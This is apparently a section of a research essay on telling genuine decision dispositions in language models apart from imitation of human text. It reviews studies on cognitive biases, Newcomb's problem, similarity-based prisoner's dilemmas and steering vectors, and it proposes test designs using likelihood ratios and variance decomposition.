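Recall explains little here, because the scenarios are not famous framing experiments. But the model might still be copying a pattern in human text, where urgent-sounding decisions usually follow urgent words. Or it might have learned a rule that gives extra weight to immediate outcomes. The results fit both explanations, and both would require the model to represent urgency. Varying the size of the immediate benefit could help to separate them, since a model following the rule should respond to that size.

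### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied when models acquire human-like biases. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the datasets developers had used to fine-tune them to follow instructions. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, contains conversations with an assistant, while T5's dataset, Flan, covers over 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds.

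They then measured 32 cognitive biases, including framing, by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one designed to trigger the bias. If fine-tuning data caused the biases, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar scores. If the biases arose before fine-tuning, versions of the same pretrained model should be more alike.

Versions of the same pretrained model were more alike than models fine-tuned on the same data. On a measure where 0 means two groups overlap and 1 means they are completely separate, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Even the highest score is low, so the groups overlapped considerably. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned.

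The difference may not come from the pretraining text. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and the experiment treats all such differences as part of pretraining.

The direction of the biases is harder to reconcile with simple copying. Positive scores mean a bias in the usual human direction:

| Bias | OLMo before fine-tuning | OLMo after | T5 before fine-tuning | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
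| Extra preference for certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Influence of prior beliefs on judging valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

Both models learned from human text, but fine-tuning moved OLMo away from the human pattern and T5 towards it. If the models had copied human text faithfully, both should have had positive scores. When the researchers swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets, most of the resulting versions kept the direction of the pretrained model they came from. Fine-tuning therefore brought out biases that had been weak or absent, while the pretrained model largely determined their direction.

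The experiment does not separate the three kinds of copying, because a model could learn published results, ways of talking and general rules during pretraining. A similarity across 32 biases also does not show where framing effects in particular come from.

Some later training may have a larger influence. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles similar but not identical to classic problems. Comparisons between related open models, such as Qwen2.5 7B and its mathematical version, suggest that training for mathematical reasoning moves choices closer to maximizing expected payoffs. Models with such training responded little to whether gambles involved gains or losses, while conversational models responded more than people did. If conversational models simply reproduced human choices, they should have responded about as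 much as people did.

However, their measure does not capture the kind of framing in the disease problem. It counts a chooser as fully consistent if they choose an option for gains as often as they reject it for losses. Someone who takes the safe option for gains and the gamble for losses, as prospect theory predicts, would therefore count as consistent. This could explain why people seemed so insensitive to framing. The results also do not show whether mathematical training would stop a model from changing its answer when the same outcomes are described as lives saved instead of deaths.

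## Which patterns of change would separate a disposition from imitation

A model could show human-like framing effects because it copies human text or because it has learned a general rule, so finding more of these effects will not show which explanation is right. Behaviour that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other would be more useful evidence.

### How much a pattern is worth

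The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports one account over another. It is the probability of the result if the first account is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the odds before the experiment by this ratio gives the odds after it. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Result | Probability if the model has a disposition | Probability if it imitates | Ratio |
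|---|---|---|---|
| Choice reverses between gain and loss wording | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Choice follows the payoffs in an unfamiliar story | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |

Someone who starts at even odds should still be at even odds after seeing the reversal. Even a thousand runs would measure the reversal more precisely but leave the ratio at 1. The second result moves the odds to 4 to 1, or 80% confidence in a disposition. If the choice had not followed the payoffs, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.8, and confidence would have fallen to 20%.

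The same result in three unfamiliar stories would bring the odds to 64 to 1 if the results were independent, but they rarely are. If one story resembles something in the training text, others by the same experimenter may too, and then the second and third results add little evidence.

The ratio of 1 also depends on which dispositions seem plausible. A model disposed to maximize expected payoffs would almost never reverse. If half of the plausible dispositions were like this, with a 0.05 chance of reversing, and the other half had a 0.6 chance, the average chance of a reversal under a disposition would be 0.325. The chance under imitation would still be 0.6, so the reversal would favour imitation by nearly two to one.

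### What each account predicts

The table compares four accounts of a model's choices. In the last, the model has no stable answer, and accidental features of the prompt determine its choice.

| Test | Single disposition | Persona selection | Text imitation | No stable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface change | Same choice | Same choice, if the persona stays | Nearly the same choice, since authors ignore labels | Large changes |
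| Reframing | Changes mainly when the options are close in value | Large changes if the wording suggests another character | Changes where human authors would write something else | Changes with no consistent direction |
| Structural change | Changes where the model's rule requires it | Each persona changes by its own rule | Changes only if people usually write something else about the new facts | No consistent response |
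| New persona | Little change where the role leaves the choice open | Large changes, but regular within each persona | Large changes that match how people write such characters | Unpredictable |
| Disguised problem | Same choice as in the famous version | Same choice, if the persona stays | Follows what people write about the new subject | Unrelated to the famous version |
| Both wordings shown together | Same choice for both, whichever comes first | Same choice for both, by the current persona's rule | Same choice for both, as in textbooks | Depends on which comes first |
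| Stated principle and actual choice | Usually agree | Agree within a persona | May differ, since principles and stories come from different texts | Agree only by chance |

Structural changes separate a disposition from imitation best when the numbers are unusual. People have written a great deal about Newcomb's problem with $1,000 in the open box, but much less about it with $500,000 there. A model disposed to maximize money could still fail this test because it calculates badly, so an experimenter should check in a separate conversation that the model can work out the expected payoffs.

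Showing a model both wordings together separates the accounts poorly, because three of them predict the same choice for both wordings. Models also tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) recommend a new chat for each prompt because a model's earlier statement of principle can influence its later choices in the same chat.

### Why the order of the options matters

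Copying human text doesn't explain sensitivity to option order any better than it explains sensitivity to labels. A model that had copied LessWrong's usual answer to Newcomb's problem, which is to take one box, should give that answer whichever option came first, and so should a model with a disposition to one-box. If swapping the order reverses the choice, the model probably has no stable answer.

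Oh and Demberg showed with driverless-car dilemmas that a habit of choosing the option in a particular position can look like an opinion. Averaging over both orders corrects for this. A model that picks the first option 90% of the time, whatever it is, averages 50% one-boxing, as a model with no view should. Another model might take one box 95% of the time when that option comes first and 55% when it comes second. Its average of 75% shows that it favours one-boxing, and the gap between the two orders shows a separate bias towards the first option.

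Order can affect answers even to factual questions. *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) cites work showing that rearranging the options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, substantially changed models' scores and ranking. A model that can answer a question correctly may still choose a wrong option when the order changes. Sensitivity to order is therefore evidence against a stable answer, but the model may still have a weak disposition toward one.

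### Dividing the variance

The earlier division of variance into a sampler's part and a prompt's part does not show whether a model is responding to the wording or the facts. Kunievsky and Evans divide it into three parts. If v is the value of an answer, I is what the user wants to know, including the relevant numbers, and p is the exact prompt, then

Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

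The first term measures how far the average answer moves when the request changes. The second measures how far it moves when only the wording changes, and the third measures how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Dividing each term by the total gives its share of the variation.

For a choice between one box and both, v can be 1 for one box and 0 for both. Here are two invented models, with the probability that each takes one box:

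| | $1,000, first wording | $1,000, second wording | $500,000, first wording | $500,000, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model Y | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each model takes one box in half of all runs, so each has a total variance of 0.25. Sampling contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or 36% of the total. In Model X the other 64% comes from the amount of money, and in Model Y it comes from the wording. A measure of overall inconsistency would give both models the same score, but only Model X's changing answers are evidence for a disposition, because they respond to the payoffs.

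Kunievsky and Evans applied their method to five open models on 15 everyday tasks, such as estimating how many trucks someone needs to move a given number of boxes. Each task had three versions with different numbers. They made 50 wordings of each version by translating the request through other languages and back into English, and collected 50 answers to each wording, for 7,500 answers per task. Sampling accounted for the largest share of the variance in every model, as expected, because the tasks left many details open. The share due to the request was lowest in the two smallest models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and generally highest in the largest, with 70 billion. The larger models were also slightly more sensitive to wording.

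On the truck task, rewording accounted for only about 0.4% of the variance in the 8-billion-parameter model's answers, but the number of boxes hardly affected them either. The largest model's answers varied more with the wording but also shifted clearly when the number of boxes changed, so they are better evidence that the model was working on the problem.

The shares depend on how the experimenter designs the test. Using more extreme numbers will usually increase the share due to the request. If a translation changes the meaning slightly, a sensible response to that change will count as sensitivity to wording. Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4o-mini check that the translations kept the original meaning, but GPT-4o-mini had also done the translating. The formula also attributes an effect to wording if the wording matters only for some numbers, for instance only when the open box holds a large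 sum.

Variance applies only to numerical answers. For choices among unordered options, such as travel destinations, Kunievsky and Evans use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are. The first share is then how much knowing the request reduces the entropy. The second is how much knowing the exact wording reduces it further, and the third is the entropy that remains.

### A test with Newcomb's problem

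Newcomb's problem suits this kind of test because the theories specify which changes should matter. Suppose the closed box can hold $1,000,000, and an experimenter varies both the predictor's accuracy and the amount in the open box. As calculated earlier, evidential decision theory favors taking only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05% with $1,000 in the open box, or above 75% with $500,000. The table gives the evidential value of each option and the choices of three kinds of model. One of these, the reciter, always repeats LessWrong's usual answer.

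| Accuracy | Open box | Value of one box | Value of both | Evidential chooser | Causal chooser | Reciter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1,000 | $600,000 | $401,000 | One | Both | One |
| 90% | $1,000 | $900,000 | $101,000 | One | Both | One |
| 60% | $500,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 | Both | Both | One |
| 90% | $500,000 | $900,000 | $600,000 | One | Both | One |

The evidential chooser takes both boxes only in the third case, which combines the $500,000 sum with the 60% predictor. A model that responded only to the large sum would take both boxes in both $500,000 cases, and one that responded only to the predictor's low accuracy would do so in both 60% cases. Only a model that combines the two facts should match the evidential chooser in all four cases.

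With repeated runs, the experimenter can measure this by calculating how much the rate of one-boxing increases when the predictor's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, both with $500,000 in the open box and with $1,000. The first increase minus the second is 1 for a perfectly consistent evidential chooser. It is 0 for a causal chooser, a reciter, and models that respond only to large sums or only to weak predictors.

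The next step is to disguise the problem. For example, a foundation may already have put $1,000,000 into a researcher's pension, but only if a forecasting program expected her to refuse a separate cash award. She must now accept or refuse the award, and her choice cannot affect the pension. Refusing corresponds to taking one box. The evidential and causal choosers should choose as they did before. Without the familiar boxes to trigger its stock answer, a reciter may follow ordinary advice about free money and accept the award in all four cases, in which case its choices would depend on the wording of the problem and not on the numbers.

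Disguising the problem can mislead the experimenter by adding new considerations. Refusing an award might seem modest or ungrateful, so the experimenter should also use a story in which one-boxing means accepting something. A capable model may still recognize Newcomb's problem, but the numbers remain useful because a model that repeats "take one box" will differ from an evidential chooser when the accuracy is 60% and the award is $500,000. A model might instead have learned the expected-value calculation from text and apply it correctly to new numbers in new stories, and that learned rule could still be a disposition.

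The four payoff cases cannot distinguish a causal chooser from a model that recites the argument for taking both boxes, because neither ever changes its answer. An experimenter could separate them by having the predictor fill the closed box after the choice, using a test of the chooser's intentions that is right 60% or 90% of the time. If the choice itself determines what the test detects, the causal chooser would then have the same thresholds as the evidential one and take one box in three of the four cases. A model that was only reciting the argument would probably keep taking both.

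Adding personas would test whether the prompt selects which of several choosers answers. The experimenter could compare the default assistant with a retired nurse and a philosophy lecturer, for example. The descriptions should not mention risk or trust in predictions, because a model told to value guaranteed outcomes might take both boxes just to follow instructions. The prompt should also state that the predictor is equally accurate for people of every kind, so that the descriptions don't give the predictor new information. If the persona view is right, the nurse might consistently choose like an evidential chooser and the lecturer like a causal one.

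Combining four payoff cases, two stories, three personas, two wordings and two option orders gives 96 prompts. Running each one 50 times for the main test takes 4,800 answers, fewer than Kunievsky and Evans collected for a single task.

*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, which describes the informal test with $1,001 in the closed box, also gives the same models' answers to the smoking lesion problem. Here a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential chooser who enjoys smoking would still refrain, because smoking would be a sign of having the gene, while a causal chooser would smoke. Six of the seven models answered, and all six chose to smoke, although they had taken one box in Newcomb's problem.

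These answers fit functional decision theory, in which an agent picks whichever output of its decision procedure would have the best results. A predictor may have modelled that procedure, but the gene does not depend on it. The answers equally fit a model that repeats what people write on LessWrong, where the theory is popular. Adding the smoking lesion therefore makes simple evidential reasoning a less likely explanation but barely helps distinguish a disposition from recitation.

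### Cooperation with similar agents

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* by Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) reports an experiment close to this design. They had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The prompt told each model to maximize its own points and gave a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own. The researchers collected ten answers in each condition.

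Many models treated the score, s, as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. On this reading, the expected payoffs are:

- cooperate: 2 × s + 0 × (1 − s) = 2s
- defect: 1 × s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1

Cooperating is better when s is above 50%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 does not change this threshold, but the threshold falls to 20% if mutual cooperation pays 5 points and to 10% if it pays 10 points. A causal chooser would defect every time, because defecting pays one point more whatever the other player does.

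Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. Kundu and colleagues tested five of the models further:

| Model | Standard game | Larger reward for cooperation | "Different" instead of "similar" | Score based on random dice or coins |
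|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Cooperates at high scores | Cooperates at lower scores | Largely unchanged | Still cooperates |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cooperates at high scores | Cooperates at lower scores | Cooperates slightly less | Mostly ignores the score |
| Gemma 4 31B | Cooperates at high scores | Cooperates at lower scores | Cooperates only at 0% different | Mostly ignores the score |
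| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80%, then stops | Cooperates more at lower scores, still less at very high ones | Always defects | Cooperates at high scores |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defects | Always defects | Always defects | Always defects |

The choices of Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma are good evidence that they follow a rule that responds to payoffs. They began cooperating at lower scores when the payoff for cooperating was higher, but multiplying all the payoffs by the same number made no real difference. Imitation could produce this pattern if the models' training data included enough similar calculations, but a model that only repeated the usual advice about prisoner's dilemmas would be unlikely to show it.

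The wording of the prompt may have encouraged cooperation. It introduced the similarity score with "Here is the twist", which a text predictor could take as a hint that the standard answer was wrong. But the hint was the same for every set of payoffs, so it doesn't explain why the models switched at different scores. An earlier version said only that the model was "X% similar to your opponent", and models interpreted this in at least three ways. If the researchers had compared that version with the final one, some changes in choice would have come from different readings of the question.

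A model that follows a rule would also show some variation. At a similarity of exactly 50%, the two options have equal expected value, so an evidential chooser has no reason to prefer either. Kimi K2.6 calculated this correctly in two runs at 50%, then cooperated in one and defected in the other. The same disagreement at 10% or 90% would be evidence against its following the rule. More reasoning also made Gemini's switch from defection to cooperation much more abrupt, as the calculation implies.

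The other tests count against the models to different degrees. Describing the players as 40% different instead of 60% similar doesn't change the facts, yet it nearly eliminated Gemma's cooperation. This rewording affected Gemini less, but Gemini also kept cooperating when the similarity score came from random dice rolls or coin tosses. Matching dice rolls are no evidence that another player will make the same choice, so an evidential chooser should have ignored them. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly did, though they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. People may make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite research in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

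GPT-5.4 mini's constant defection fits a causal disposition. In one answer at 100% similarity, it reasoned that defecting was better whatever the other player did, so both would defect. But this is also the standard textbook argument, and a model that recited it would defect just as consistently. As in Newcomb's problem, a version in which the model's choice causes the other player's would help to distinguish a causal disposition from recitation. A causal chooser should cooperate in that version if the effect is strong enough.

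### Stated principles and actual choices

Another way to look for a disposition is to compare a model's answers about general principles with its choices in concrete cases. Gu and colleagues wrote 23 questions about general principles and paired each with several concrete choices. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then whether a driverless car should swerve into one person to avoid five. They used ten paraphrases of each general question. Their measure is the absolute difference between how often a model's general answers favoured a principle and how often its concrete choices matched that principle.

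The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is a complete reversal. GPT-4.1's difference was largest on questions about returning favours and similar behaviour, where it averaged 0.617 and Gemini averaged 0.288. Gemini's was largest on moral questions, at 0.423 compared with 0.241 for GPT-4.1. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reversed completely.

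Some of the gap arises because the two prompts ask different questions. One general question was whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the matching choice, the model was told that it was Peter and asked which of two women he liked. A model could answer that most people care more about looks and then play a Peter who prefers money, without contradicting itself. Chance also adds to the average gap. If a model were evenly split on a question and each frequency came from ten answers, the expected difference between the two frequencies would be about 0.18 even if nothing had changed.

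The models in this study also only answered questions, so the study does not show whether they would act on their choices. A closer test would give a model an account and have it accept or refuse the award in the disguised Newcomb problem. In a separate conversation, the experimenter could ask what someone in that position should do. *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one boxing* raises the related question of whether it matters if a prompt asks what a model would do or what it should do. These answers need not contradict each other if they differ, since people also fail to do what they think they should.

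Training can make a model's choices and stated views change together. In the experiment that rewarded Kimi K2.6 for defecting against copies of itself, some of the training games used ordinary stories, such as two vendors deciding whether to cut their prices. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that the model was 3.4 times as likely after training to name causal decision theory when asked which theory is correct. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side, and two moved the other way. Training on choices therefore affected the model's answers to abstract questions, which is evidence that its choices and stated views have something in common. What they have in common could still be a persona rather than one disposition across all personas.

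A model can also understand a theory without acting on it, just as a philosophy student can explain a theory she rejects. The questions used with Kimi come from a benchmark by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, which separately tests how well models reason about decision theory and which theory they favour. The two scores were related, with more capable models tending to favour one-boxing. But a model that correctly explains what an evidential chooser would do may still choose differently itself.

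Even a model's reasoning about its own choice can mislead. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated in one run that cooperating had the higher expected payoff, and cooperated. In another, it gave the causal argument and defected. Either transcript alone would suggest that the model had a settled decision theory. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as correct in all 100 runs, but that could reflect a strong disposition or a well-learned answer. Their choices in unfamiliar games would be better evidence.

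### Steering a model towards one box

Researchers have also tried to change tendencies such as one-boxing by steering, the technique that shifted Gemma's choices between tasks. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of questions, each about a behaviour such as one-boxing. For each set, researchers record the model's activations when the prompt contains the answer that fits the behaviour and when it contains the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the two over 250 questions. They then test whether adding this vector to the activations increases the model's preference for the matching answer on 500 new questions.

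Steering usually worked on average, but in about a third of cases it pushed the model's preference the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets of questions, so the average is a poor guide to how well one-boxing can be steered. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering worked better when the differences between activations pointed in similar directions. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and none was clearly best. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found across several model families that steering works better when the activations for the two answers are easier to separate.

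A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a model has no disposition, because the model may represent its tendency in a way that one direction cannot capture. Successful steering can also be misleading. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that some vectors may work only because of features of the prompt or other biases, such as a preference for particular answer letters, and not because they represent the intended concept.

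The four payoff cases could help show what a one-boxing vector does. Suppose an experimenter applied one to a model that always takes both boxes. If the vector made the model reason like an evidential chooser, the model should switch to one box in three cases but still take both when the accuracy is 60% and the open box holds $500,000. If the vector just made the model favour one-boxing, the model would switch in all four. If it only made the model favour the letter "A", the effect would reverse if the experimenter swapped the options.
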